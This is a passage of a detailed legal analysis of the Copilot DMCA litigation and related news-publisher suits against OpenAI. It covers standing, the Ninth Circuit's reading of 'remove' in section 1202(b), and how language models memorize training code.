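The comparison with broadcasters is weaker. Congress wrote a conditional exemption for broadcasters into the statute but none for software companies, and judges often infer from an exception for one group that others don't have it. Bersh answers that Congress only wanted to remove doubt about a result that already followed from the knowledge requirement. That may be true, but a committee's comment on an earlier draft is weak support for excusing a different industry almost thirty years later.

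The complaint also gives reason to doubt the claim about what developers can detect. As Tigar quoted it in June 2024, it says GitHub's filter hides a suggestion if there is "a match, or a near match" with public code. The programmers did not say how near a match had to be, and the filter may do little more than ignore spacing. Still, if developers should be liable for whatever they can feasibly prevent, liability should cover near matches and expand as filters improve. Bersh's own footnotes cite technical work that focuses on "near-verbatim" overlap. Developers could also avoid some of the problem by training only on code that does not require attribution, though this would leave them with far less code.

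Bersh's case for urgency depends partly on the size of the possible damages, and one calculation in the article is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Bersh supposes that one million people each generate ten outputs a year and that one output in 10,000 repeats copyrighted material, and arrives at $25 billion. The correct figure, even at the maximum of $25,000 per violation, is $25 million:

1,000,000 users × 10 outputs ÷ 10,000 × $25,000 = $25 million

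Correcting the error doesn't remove the concern. Bersh reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and with that figure the same assumptions give damages of between $1.75 billion and $17.5 billion. But Bersh also found seven AI cases with section 1202 claims, and trial judges had dismissed at least one of those claims in every case.

The hardest problem for any identicality rule is the defendant who deliberately changes 1% of a work. Bersh would address this by making the rule a rebuttable presumption. If the output is not identical, the judge presumes that the developer lacked the necessary knowledge, but the plaintiff can respond by showing bad faith. If the output is identical, the judge presumes that the developer had that knowledge, and the developer can try to show that the match was a coincidence or that both works came from a third source.

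This closes the loophole but gives up much of the rule's simplicity. Bersh first writes that judges would not need to examine knowledge when the output is not identical, but later writes that they must stop dismissing cases over identicality before examining knowledge. The second version could have helped the programmers. They alleged bad faith, claiming that GitHub had adjusted Copilot to get copies past its own filter. A judge who found this plausible would have had to let the claim continue even though the copies were not identical.

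## Could the programmers sue without proof that their code had reached anyone?

The Ninth Circuit held that the programmers had standing to sue, even though they had not identified any customer who had received their code. The panel had to decide this first because a federal court cannot rule on a claim unless the person bringing it has standing. If the companies had won on standing, they would not have obtained the ruling that Copilot removes nothing. That ruling is more useful to them than a win on standing, which would have left another programmer with better evidence of injury free to bring the same claim.

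### The test in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

The Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff must have an injury that the defendant probably caused and that a court could probably remedy. The injury must be concrete, affect the plaintiff personally, and either have already happened or be imminent.

The current test for a concrete injury comes from *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court allowed those people to claim damages. The other 6,332 had the same kind of false alert in their files, and TransUnion might have broken the same law in handling those files, but these people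 lost because they could not show that it had sent the alerts to any business during the period at issue.

The Court looked for a close historical analogue, a similar harm that American courts have traditionally let people sue over. The match doesn't have to be exact. For the credit reports, the analogue was defamation, which requires that the false statement reach someone other than the victim. The Court compared an alert that stays in the bureau's files to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

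This limits the value of statutory damages under the DMCA. Congress can let a plaintiff recover damages without proving the amount of a loss, but the plaintiff still needs a concrete injury to sue.

If a risk of future harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial, the plaintiff can ask for an injunction, which is a court order to stop or change the conduct. To seek damages, the plaintiff needs some additional concrete harm, because courts assess standing separately for each remedy.

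### Which programmers could claim damages

In his first ruling, in May 2023, Tigar held that the programmers could not seek damages, because their original complaint contained no example of Copilot repeating code that any of them had written. But he let them seek an injunction, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would repeat their code in the future. Skadden's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss Sheds Light* (2023) notes that he relied partly on the complaint's description of GitHub's own research into how often Copilot repeats code.

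The amended complaint contained examples from Does 1, 2 and 5, and the companies raised three objections to them. One was that the programmers had manufactured the injury by typing in their own code. For this the companies relied on *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which lawyers, journalists and others had spent money to protect their conversations from government surveillance. The Supreme Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come.

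In his January 2024 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Tigar wrote, "This case is not Clapper." The plaintiffs in *Clapper* feared something that might not happen, while Copilot had already produced the programmers' code. He added that an injury can count even if the plaintiff deliberately causes it. In *FEC v. Cruz* (2022), the Supreme Court let Senator Ted Cruz challenge a limit on how much of his loan his campaign could repay from later donations, even though he had lent more than that limit in order to sue.

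The companies also argued that no real customer would enter such prompts, and that nobody had shown any demand for copying this code. "Maybe so," Tigar answered, but a plaintiff does not have to show this to have standing for damages. He treated the amount of damages as a separate question. The companies also objected that the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced the examples before they sued. Tigar found it sufficient that the examples predated the amended complaint, which had replaced the original.

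Does 1, 2 and 5 could therefore seek both damages and an injunction. Does 3 and 4 still had no example of their own, so Tigar permanently dismissed their request for damages and let them seek only an injunction.

His ruling on damages is open to doubt. The only people known to have received this code were on the programmers' own side, and they already knew who had written it. If the right analogue is defamation, the code resembles a false credit report that only its subject has read. The ruling is easier to defend if the right analogue is copyright infringement, because an unauthorized copy can infringe even if nobody else sees it.

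### The argument in the Ninth Circuit

The companies raised standing again on appeal. Weld (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Ask 9th Circ. To Toss Coders' DMCA Claims*, reported that the companies called the injuries hypothetical. They said the programmers had to show that ordinary users were likely to enter prompts that would produce the programmers' code. GitHub added that nobody had alleged this code appeared often enough to be part of any statistical pattern the model would learn. OpenAI argued that the optional filter for matching suggestions made an exact copy even less likely.

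In *Appellants' Reply Brief*, Panuccio, Ezray and colleagues (2025) argued for the programmers that the injury was complete as soon as the companies removed the notices, whether or not anyone later received the code. They compared this to recklessly damaging a painting, which injures the artist's property even if the artist never shows or sells it. They added that programmers who release free code lose the benefits of attribution, which builds their reputation and helps them track how others improve the project.

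The argument about a completed injury mainly suits the input theory, which the panel refused to consider. For the output theory, the programmers needed to show that Copilot was likely to repeat their code in the future, and their lawyers turned to numbers. They wrote that Copilot had more than 15 million users and processed over 400 million queries a day. They applied GitHub's figure of about 1% for suggestions that match public code:

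400,000,000 queries × 1% × 365 days = 1.46 billion matches a year

This calculation shows that Copilot often repeats somebody's code, but the programmers had to show that it was likely to repeat theirs. If the matches were spread evenly across the 518 million projects that GitHub says it hosts, each project would get about three a year. The real spread is almost certainly uneven, because a common function or license header can appear in thousands of projects, and Copilot might never repeat an obscure file. The lawyers also applied a percentage already in the 2022 complaint to a much newer count of queries.

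The companies cited *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), in which the Supreme Court refused to let an environmental group rely on the statistical likelihood that some unidentified member would be harmed. Panuccio and colleagues replied that their clients were suing over their own injuries and could point to Copilot's output of their own code. This answer is good for Does 1, 2 and 5 but weaker for Does 3 and 4, who had only the general figures and the fact that their code was on GitHub.

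Panuccio and colleagues responded to the objection that the programmers had written the prompts themselves. They compared the programmers to the tester in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), who posed as a renter to expose racial discrimination and whom the Supreme Court allowed to sue. They also said that programmers routinely give Copilot an existing function to complete, and that the companies' own records would show what customers actually type.

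The comparison with *Havens* is imperfect. The housing law gave the tester a right to truthful information, and the landlord's agent lied to the tester directly. A programmer who prompts Copilot with their own file is not misled about who wrote it. The programmer's test is better seen as evidence of what Copilot might give to other people, which helps to establish a future risk.

### What the Ninth Circuit held

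The panel agreed with the programmers that they could sue. According to a summary by court staff, which is not part of the opinion, they had standing "because they plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury".

Miller's account of the facts includes the allegations that support this, about identical copies, the effect of a larger model and the examples of the programmers' own code. He also described the injury as something that might happen, writing that the programmers "believe that Copilot and Codex may reproduce their code without attribution".

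*TransUnion* requires a substantial risk of harm for an injunction. That risk alone would not support the programmers' claim for billions of dollars in statutory damages, which would need more, such as Tigar's finding that Does 1, 2 and 5 had already suffered an injury. The difference did not affect the outcome of this appeal, because the programmers lost on the meaning of the statute and so could get neither remedy under it.

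The holding is also limited because the panel reached it before either side had to present evidence. If the claim had gone forward, the programmers would have had to prove that the risk was real.

### *Raw Story v. OpenAI* in the trial court

Two news publishers, Raw Story Media and AlterNet Media, fared worse under the same test in New York. They sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it removed CMI from thousands of articles before using them to train ChatGPT. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) says they had published more than 400,000 news features, investigations and opinion columns. Like the programmers, they did not sue for copyright infringement.

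OpenAI had not published its training data, so the publishers relied on what they called "approximations" of it. These suggested that their articles appeared there without authors' names or other CMI. According to Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), the publishers also reasoned that a model trained on articles with their CMI would reproduce it in its answers. That inference is weak because a model can learn from an author's name without repeating it every time.

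Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case on November 7, 2024. She held that removing CMI from articles to train a model does not cause a concrete injury if nobody distributes the articles without it. The publishers therefore could not claim damages. They also could not seek an injunction. Panuccio and colleagues later pointed out that the publishers, unlike the programmers, had given no examples of the model reproducing their work and had not alleged how often it might do so. Sookman (2024) wrote in *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI* that no court had previously dismissed a CMI claim for lack of standing.

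Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same New York trial court, reached the opposite conclusion in a case that another news outlet, The Intercept, brought against OpenAI. His opinion came out in February 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reports that he compared the injury from removing CMI to the harm in traditional copyright suits, although the right against removal is fairly new. A copyright owner can sue over an unauthorized copy that the copier never publishes, so Rakoff did not require The Intercept to show that its articles had reached the public. ChatGPT Is Eating the World found it curious that he did not mention McMahon's decision.

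McMahon refused to let Raw Story and AlterNet amend their complaint. The case then moved to Judge Sidney Stein, who had taken over the copyright suits against OpenAI. In June 2025, he declined to reconsider her decision. Moreno (2025) reported in *Judge Denies Raw Story, AlterNet's Bid To Revive OpenAI Suit* that he told the publishers they could appeal.

### The Second Circuit's decision of December 4, 2026

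The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, heard the case on March 18, 2026. Keller (2026) reports in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* that one judge was surprised OpenAI's lawyer could not explain whether the company's system had copied the articles while allegedly removing their CMI.

This detail was central to the court's decision on December 4, 2026, when it voted 2 to 1 to vacate the dismissal. Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that the publishers had plausibly alleged that OpenAI made unauthorized copies of their articles while removing the CMI (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own case, described the process as text extraction. Software that extracts text from a web page creates a new file containing the article, and it can omit the author's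 name and the copyright notice. The majority therefore compared the alleged injury to copyright infringement, for which people have long been able to sue.

Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm if the CMI had stayed attached. His objection is serious because OpenAI would have had to copy the articles to train on them in any case, and the publishers would have been no better off if the copies had included their authors' names. In his view, the injury came from the copying, but the publishers had sued only over CMI.

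The majority can answer that, on the publishers' account, OpenAI removed the CMI by making a copy without it, so the act that allegedly violated section 1202(b) also caused the traditional kind of harm. But this makes standing depend on a technical detail, because a company that deleted the CMI from a copy it already had, without making another, might fall outside the majority's reasoning.

The publishers had also argued more broadly that losing CMI is an injury in itself. The court left that question "for another day". It also did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. It sent the case back with directions to let the publishers amend their complaint, which McMahon and Stein had refused to allow.

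### Whether the two appeals courts agree

The Ninth and Second Circuits both allowed the plaintiffs to sue, and neither required proof that a member of the public had received the work without its CMI. Their reasons differed. The Ninth Circuit, considering notices missing from a model's output, relied on the risk that Copilot would repeat the programmers' code. The Second Circuit relied on copying that had allegedly already happened, in a case about notices stripped before training.

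The two decisions don't conflict, but neither would necessarily have helped the plaintiffs in the other case. Raw Story and AlterNet had no examples of ChatGPT repeating their articles, so they would have struggled to show the kind of risk that the programmers alleged. The programmers would have had trouble with the Second Circuit's analogy, because open-source licenses let anyone copy a file if the notices stay with it. A news publisher can say that it never gave OpenAI permission to copy an article, but a programmer has to explain why a copy made for training was unauthorized, and that explanation depends on the missing notices. The question that the Second Circuit left open may therefore matter more to open-source authors than the one it decided.

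## Why did the court hold that Copilot removes nothing?

After finding that the programmers could sue, the panel held that they had not described a violation of section 1202(b), because Copilot as they described it never removes a notice from anything. Miller wrote that a person who creates a new work without CMI "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything", as quoted in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). The article's headline mistakenly calls the ruling a district court decision.

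Tigar had certified the question of whether section 1202(b) requires an identical copy, and the lawyers had argued it at length. Miller instead decided the case on whether anyone had removed anything.

### Removing a notice and leaving one out

In ordinary English, removing something means taking it away from where it was, and altering something means changing what already exists. A painter who copies a signed landscape but leaves off the signature has done neither, because the signature is still on the original canvas, unchanged. The painter may have infringed the landscape's copyright, but that is a separate claim with its own requirements.

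The programmers' best answer is that most copying, and nearly all digital copying, produces a new object. Suppose an office worker lays a strip of paper over the copyright line of a report and makes fifty photocopies. The original still has its line and the photocopies never had one, yet most people would say that the worker removed the notice. Someone who copies everything below a file's header into a new file deletes nothing either. If "remove" meant only deleting a notice from the copy that carried it, anyone could get around section 1202(b) by making a new copy without the notice.

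Miller's rule could be read less narrowly. As CCIA quotes it, a plaintiff must allege removal "from copies of existing protected works". The office worker starts from a copy that carries the notice and keeps the notice off the next copy, which a judge could reasonably call removal. The painter also starts from a signed canvas but repaints the scene by hand, so it is harder to identify a moment when anyone removed the signature.

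Tigar had once thought the distinction between removing a notice and leaving it out made little practical difference. He had a point about recipients, since a customer who gets a function without its author's name is equally uninformed whether someone deleted the name or never wrote it. But a law against removing notices is different from a law that requires people to include them, and Congress has also written the second kind. Under section 108 of Title 17, a library that relies on a special exemption to copy a work must include the copyright notice that appears on the original. Congress revised that requirement in the DMCA, the same act that created section 1202. This supports Miller only modestly, since drafters do not always choose their words with neighboring sections in mind, but it shows that Congress knew how to require a notice.

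The programmers can't rely on the word "alter" either. If Copilot reproduced a function by Doe 2 and put somebody else's name above it, Doe 2's own notice would still be unchanged at the top of Doe 2's file. The other name would be false CMI, which falls under section 1202(a), and the programmers no longer had a claim under that section.

### The need for an existing copy

In copyright law, a work is a composition, such as a novel or a program, and a copy is a physical object that contains it, such as a printed book or a disk. The statute defines CMI as information conveyed with copies of a work, and the companies had used that definition to defend the identicality requirement. The definition fits Miller's rule better, because it focuses on whether there was a copy with a notice on it, and a judge can ask that without comparing two texts line by line.

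The programmers' strongest objection also rests on this distinction. Miller wrote that Copilot and Codex "create new works that never contained that information". But if Copilot repeats Doe 2's function word for word, it has made a new copy of Doe 2's work, not a new work in the copyright sense. The suggestion then looks much more like the office worker's photocopies than like original code.

The best reply is to give up the phrase "new work" and keep the rest of the rule. A suggestion that reproduces a work is a copy, but people can reproduce a work without removing a notice from anything. A singer who hears a song on the radio and records it the next day may infringe the copyright, but removes no credit from any record. On this view, the holding depends on the fact that Copilot does not start from a copy with a notice when it answers a prompt, and much less on whether its output is a "new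 work".

Panuccio and colleagues argued in the programmers' reply brief that the CMI had been removed from existing works. The obvious candidates are the files in the repositories, which carried names and licenses when the companies collected them. But any removal from those files happened before or during training, which makes it part of the input theory that the panel treated as forfeited. For the output theory, the programmers needed an existing copy that was involved later, when a customer typed a prompt.

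### Predicting code and retrieving it

Miller relied on the programmers' own description of Copilot as a tool that predicts likely completions. Such a tool does not open Doe 2's file and copy the function without the header.

Miller reportedly contrasted this with a search engine that retrieves stored copies. A code search service, for example, might keep every public file on its own disks. When a user enters a few words, the service finds a matching file, cuts off the first twenty lines with the author's name and license, and displays the rest. The user might see exactly the same code that Copilot would have suggested, but Miller's rule treats the two services differently because only the search service removes CMI from an existing copy.

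The programmers could answer that Copilot's output may be a copy even if Copilot chooses its words by prediction. Their complaint also alleged verbatim copies of their own code. Read in their favor, that allegation suggests that a model able to repeat a passage found in only one place on GitHub must contain that passage in some form. If it does, the contrast with the search engine is much weaker.

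This is the most doubtful step in the ruling. Whether a model contains copies of its training files is a factual question. Researchers have a good deal of evidence on it, but the panel ruled before either side could present any. Still, plaintiffs are responsible for what they allege. The programmers' complaint described Copilot's output as likely completions, and the rules require a judge to accept that description as true.

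The programmers would also need to show both that the model stored a passage and that the stored copy included the notice. A model could learn a function from Doe 2's file and the text of a license from hundreds of thousands of other files, without keeping any connection between the function and the license. If Copilot then produced the function alone, it would be hard to say which copy had lost its notice. Evidence of storage would help the programmers much more if they could show that the model reproduces the header and the code together when nothing stops it.

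The programmers alleged roughly this, that the companies had altered Copilot to stop it from producing license text. The strength of the allegation depends on how the companies did it. If they made the model less likely to generate license text, they stopped Copilot from writing notices but did not remove any from code that had them. If they ran a separate program that deleted the license from a finished suggestion before the customer saw it, that program removed a notice from a copy that had one, however briefly. A future plaintiff who can allege the second mechanism, with supporting facts, would have a much better claim under Miller's rule than these programmers had.

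### Why the claim about distribution failed too

The programmers also sued under (b)(3), which covers distributing works stripped of their CMI. The companies do distribute Copilot's suggestions, but (b)(3) also requires them to know that CMI "has been removed." They can know this only if somebody has removed it, so a complaint that describes no removal fails under (b)(3) for the same reason as under (b)(1).

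The programmers' best argument is that (b)(3) does not specify who must have removed the CMI, or when. A bookseller who knowingly sells pirated books without their copyright pages is liable even if someone else tore the pages out years ago. By the same logic, the companies could be liable if they stripped the notices before training and then distributed the code through Copilot, even though Copilot itself removes nothing when it answers a prompt. This argument might persuade another court, but it depends on a removal before or during training, so it failed along with the input theory.

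A second version doesn't depend on how the companies handled the files. People often copy open-source code into their own repositories, and some of them delete the author's notice. If the companies trained Copilot on one of those stripped copies, someone did remove CMI from an existing copy, and Copilot may later have passed the code on. But the plaintiffs would struggle to prove that the companies knew about the removal. A company that collects billions of lines of code will rarely know that one user deleted one programmer's name from one file, and after *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, a general awareness that people delete notices is unlikely to be enough.

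### Infringement claims in another form

Miller also considered what would follow if leaving out a notice counted as removing it. The panel declined to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims", according to Vaughan-Nichols, who quotes the opinion. Many ordinary infringers leave out the author's name. A songwriter who borrows a melody does not print the earlier composer's copyright notice on the album, and a company that imitates a rival's software does not reproduce the rival's license. Each might face a second claim under the programmers' reading, with a minimum award for every violation.

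Miller reportedly saw a danger of ruinous damages in this, and the programmers themselves had estimated damages at more than $9 billion. The briefs for the companies emphasized the same concern. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from CCIA and Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, warned of a "dangerous super-copyright".

The programmers can make three replies. First, Congress set the amounts and applied them to each violation, so a judge who finds them excessive disagrees with Congress. Second, the law already protects defendants, because a plaintiff must prove knowledge and section 1203 lets a judge reduce an award against a defendant who had no reason to think its acts were a violation. Third, the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits statutory penalties that are wholly out of proportion to the offense, as the Supreme Court recognized in 1919 in a case about railroad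 fares.

Their third reply comes from a decision that Miller himself cited on the purpose of the DMCA. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that part of section 1201, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, applies even if no infringement follows. The programmers could argue that if Congress meant one half of this law to go further than ordinary copyright, judges have no reason to be alarmed when the other half does too.

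These replies weaken the argument from consequences more than they support the programmers' reading. *MDY* still required someone to break a digital lock, and section 1202(b) still requires someone to remove or alter CMI. The fear of large awards is a reason to be cautious about reading "remove" broadly, but it would not justify excusing a company that had deleted authors' names from a million files. Nothing in the quoted parts of the opinion would excuse such a company.

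Karen Sandler, who directs the Software Freedom Conservancy, told Vaughan-Nichols that under the decision, Copilot's output could still infringe copyright. The ruling makes most sense read that way. An owner whose code reappears in a suggestion may have a copyright claim, with its usual requirements and defenses. The panel refused only to let section 1202(b) substitute for that claim.

### Would the programmers have gained a right to be credited?

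US law gives authors no general right to be named. A 1990 act gives that right to the creators of some paintings, sculptures and other visual art. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to let a company use trademark law to demand credit for a television series whose copyright had expired. Groups supporting GitHub feared that the programmers would use section 1202(b) to obtain a right to credit that Congress had otherwise granted only rarely.

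EFF emphasized that the programmers had not alleged that the new code infringed anything. A duty to include an author's name on code that doesn't infringe the author's copyright cannot come from copyright's ordinary rules, so it has to come from a new right.

Panuccio and colleagues denied that their clients were asking for any such right, saying the clients wanted the companies to leave existing notices alone. This is convincing for the input theory, since a company could comply by not deleting anything. It is less convincing for the output theory, which would have imposed a duty to credit people: Copilot would have had to identify whose code a suggestion resembled, find that person's notice and license, and attach them.

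Open-source authors can reply, as a novelist could not, that they were demanding only the credit their licenses already required. But those licenses impose obligations separate from the statute's. Miller described the attribution condition as applying to any copy "or derivative" of the code. Under the rule that CCIA quotes, a derivative work without CMI is not enough for a claim under section 1202, so a company can break the license without violating the statute.

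Authors' organizations were on both sides among the outside groups that filed briefs, known as *amici curiae*. The Authors Guild supported the programmers, as did the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and STM, an association of scientific, technical and medical publishers. Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, supported the companies. EFF, the consumer group Public Knowledge, a group of intellectual property law professors and the two technology trade associations also supported the companies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists one more brief, from the app developers' association ACT, which supported neither party.

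At the hearing on February 11, 2026, the judges gave few signs of how they would rule. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) said they asked how to draw the proper legal lines. Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear* reported that they questioned how likely AI models were to infringe. According to MLex, a legal news service, the judges did not indicate whether they agreed with the programmers about identical copies, but they doubted that anyone had been injured. Seven months later, they ruled for the programmers on injury, despite the doubts MLex had reported, and against them on the statute.

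Microsoft's lawyer also began with injury. Federal judges must be satisfied about standing at every stage of a case. A viewer who commented on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Video of oral argument in Doe 1 v. Github before 9th Circuit* (2026) mistakenly thought standing was a matter for the trial court, and so considered this a waste of the lawyer's limited time. The same viewer thought OpenAI's lawyer did better by warning against treating any copying as a violation of section 1202(b) without requiring what a plaintiff normally has to prove for infringement. Miller's remark about run-of-the-mill claims is close to that warning.

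### What became of the identicality requirement

The panel upheld Tigar's result without requiring the two works to be identical for liability. The test that CCIA quotes does not include the word "identical", and a plaintiff who alleges facts showing that someone removed or altered the CMI can proceed even if the works differ.

Tigar had compared the plaintiff's work with the defendant's and dismissed the claim if they did not match. Miller looks at what the defendant did to a copy. The two tests often give the same answer, but some claims pass only the first and others only the second, as the table shows. The table covers only removal, so a plaintiff who succeeds on that question would still have to prove knowledge.

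| Alleged facts | Tigar's requirement | Miller's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A person copies a file and deletes the author's name | Passes | Passes |
| A person copies a file, deletes the author's name and rewords a few lines | Fails | Passes |
| A model predicts code identical to a licensed file, without the notice | Passes | Fails without facts showing removal |
| A model predicts code that resembles a licensed file, without the notice | Fails | Fails without facts showing removal |

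The second row shows the loophole that had most worried the programmers' supporters. STM pointed out that text is especially easy to alter. The News/Media Alliance accused GitHub of defending the mass removal of CMI by arguing that the copies were not identical. Miller's rule closes this loophole when someone starts from an existing copy, because changing a few words afterward doesn't undo the deletion.

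The publishers' brief helped the programmers less than the publishers probably hoped. It attacked the identicality requirement but assumed that GitHub had removed something, and the panel rejected that assumption when it ruled against the programmers. STM's argument from international treaties has the same weakness. The 1996 treaty behind section 1202 requires countries to act against people who "remove or alter" electronic information of this kind, and it defines the information partly by whether it is attached to a copy of a work. This is a reasonable argument against requiring identical copies, but it gives no reason to treat a missing notice as a removed one.

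The third row matters more for language models, and in that row Miller's rule is harsher on authors than Tigar's. The programmers had spent years trying to find examples close enough to satisfy Tigar. Under Miller's approach, their claim would have failed even with a perfect match if they still described Copilot as a tool that predicts new code. Bersh's proposal would have kept developers liable for exact matches, but the Ninth Circuit's rule protects them unless the plaintiff can show how the notice was removed.

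So the programmers lost the appeal although the panel did not adopt the identical-copy requirement they had asked it to reject. The briefs had given them some warning that this could happen. Their *Appellants' Opening Brief* argued that no identical copy is necessary, and in the reply Panuccio and colleagues claimed that the companies had conceded the point. But GitHub and Microsoft had conceded little, because they had not been insisting on literal identity, and their main argument, that no CMI can be removed from a work that has none, did not depend on it.

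Panuccio and colleagues also objected to what they called the companies' "weighty factor" theory, in which a close match would count heavily without being strictly necessary. They said the companies had waived the right to raise it. Pressing this supposed concession was risky because it drew attention to the question the programmers had most trouble answering, which was whether anyone had removed the CMI. If identity is only a factor, a judge needs to know what it is a factor in deciding, and removal is the natural answer.

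EFF and Public Knowledge (2025) had defended the identicality requirement as a way to keep section 1202 tied to preventing infringement and to limit abusive claims. They got most of this without the requirement. In July 2025, EFF had said the requirement rested on the idea that section 1202 applies when someone removes CMI from an existing work, not when CMI is missing from a new one. Miller kept that idea but dropped the requirement that trial judges had built on it. On the day of the decision, Mullin wrote that the panel had agreed with EFF's brief, which is right about the reasoning but slightly overstates the agreement on the rule.

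### How similarity can still be evidence

Similarity can still serve as circumstantial evidence of removal, a role that CCIA acknowledged. This means a judge or jury can infer removal from it even if nobody saw the removal happen.

Suppose a company publishes a program that matches Doe 2's file almost line by line, including a misspelled variable name and a comment about a bug that Doe 2 fixed years ago. The match makes it very likely that someone at the company copied the file. Anyone who copies a whole file also copies its header, so if the header is missing, someone probably deleted it. Doe 2 can infer the deletion without a witness. A few changed lines would hardly weaken this inference, but under Tigar's requirement they could have ended the case.

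With Copilot, the first step is still strong. If a suggestion contains Doe 2's misspelled variable, the model almost certainly learned it from Doe 2's file or a copy of it. The second step, inferring removal from the missing notice, is weak because a model that predicts code a few lines at a time will often produce a function without a header whether or not anyone has removed anything. The header appears once, at the top of the file, and the customer may have asked for something in the middle.

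Other evidence could strengthen the second step, such as an engineer's message about deleting license text from suggestions, or a test in which the model produces the header and the code together until someone switches on a filter. But the company usually holds this evidence, and a plaintiff normally gets access to it only after surviving a motion to dismiss. A drawback of Miller's rule is that an author may be right that a company removed the notice but have no way to find the facts that the court wants to see in the complaint.

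Judges have some room to apply this rule less strictly. They generally accept allegations made "on information and belief" when the defendant has the facts and the rest of the complaint makes the allegations plausible. In the next cases under this rule, the parties will probably argue mainly about how much similarity makes removal plausible, and whether the answer is the same for a person and a model.

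### Three examples

If a website scans a newspaper photograph that has the photographer's name printed beside it, crops out the name and publishes the picture, it has clearly removed the credit under Miller's rule, because it took the credit off a copy that had it. That would be true even if the website also adjusted the colors or trimmed the edges, although a strict requirement of identity might have led to a different result. The photographer would still have to prove that the website acted with the necessary knowledge. Another federal appeals court considered a similar case in *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group* (2011), in which a radio station had scanned a magazine photograph of two of its hosts and posted it without the photographer's printed credit. The court held that such a credit can be CMI and revived the photographer's claim.

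In the second, harder example, a programmer leaves a job and types out a file at home from memory, without the header that named its author. The programmer has no copy to work from and deletes nothing. If the result is close enough to the original, it may well infringe, because copying from memory is still copying. But Miller's words about a person who makes a new work and fails to include CMI seem to fit this programmer, so there is probably no violation of section 1202(b).

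Small changes to the story make the answer less certain. Suppose the programmer has the original open on a second screen and types everything except the header, deliberately skipping the notice it contains. The result is the same as if the programmer had pasted the whole file and deleted the header, and it would be strange for liability to depend on which method was used. A judge could reasonably find removal here. But a programmer who types from memory may also remember the header and decide to leave it out. The quoted parts of the opinion do not establish when copying without a notice becomes removing one.

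In the third example, a customer types the first line of a function, and a model produces 40 lines identical to a licensed file, without the file's copyright notice. If the file's author sues in the Ninth Circuit and describes the model as the programmers described Copilot, the claim that the model removed the notice fails. The exact match alone doesn't help the author, because the programmers' complaint also alleged identical copies. The 40 lines would be strong evidence that the model had learned from the file, and could be the center of an infringement claim.

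The result is open if the author can allege that the lines got there in a different way. A coding agent can search a public repository, copy a function from a file and paste it into the customer's project. If it leaves out the license, it has acted much like the search service in Miller's reported contrast, and the existing copy is easy to identify. A customer can also paste a licensed file into the prompt and ask for a tidier version, and the model may return the code without its header. That case also starts with a copy that has a notice, but the judge would have to decide whether the customer or the company removed the notice, and whether either meant to.

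## Does a language model keep copies of the code it was trained on?

Language models memorize some passages of their training data well enough to reproduce them almost word for word. Researchers have recovered license texts, functions and at least one whole novel from models. Models seem to learn only general patterns from most of their training data. Most of Copilot's output is therefore better described as new code that the model predicts than as stored copies that a search engine retrieves, but this distinction fits poorly when the model has memorized the passage it predicts.

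There is good evidence that researchers can make models repeat code, but much less evidence about how often this happens to ordinary customers. Courts in Germany and England have reached opposite conclusions on whether a model that can repeat a work also contains a copy of it under copyright law, and no US court has decided.

### How a passage gets into a model

A language model predicts tokens, which are pieces of text such as words, parts of words or symbols. Training on each passage slightly adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that it is more likely to predict the tokens that came next in that passage.

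The MIT License, a common open-source license, contains the words "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge". Many other words could follow "granted", such as "to" or "by". If this phrase appeared once in the training data, the weights would shift a little toward "free", and later sentences would shift them back. But a huge number of repositories contain this license, and each copy shifts the weights in the same direction. Eventually the model gives nearly all the probability to "free", then to "of", then to "charge", and so on to the end of the license.

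Nobody can open a model's weights and find the license stored as a block of text. Lemley and Cooper (2026) write in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that even the people who build a model usually don't know exactly what it has retained or where. Mark Lemley is a Stanford law professor who has represented AI companies in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026. A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale.

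The weights stay the same while customers use the model, but the output can vary because a separate step, called decoding, chooses each token. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt normally produces the same text. Other methods choose partly at random, favoring more probable tokens.

### A worked example

The chance of getting an exact passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 99.9%, the chance of getting all 50 is:

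0.999^50 ≈ 0.95

Fifty tokens is roughly five lines of code. The chance falls quickly as the model becomes less certain:

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of an exact 50-token continuation |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 87% | 0.1% |
| 50% | About 1 in a quadrillion |

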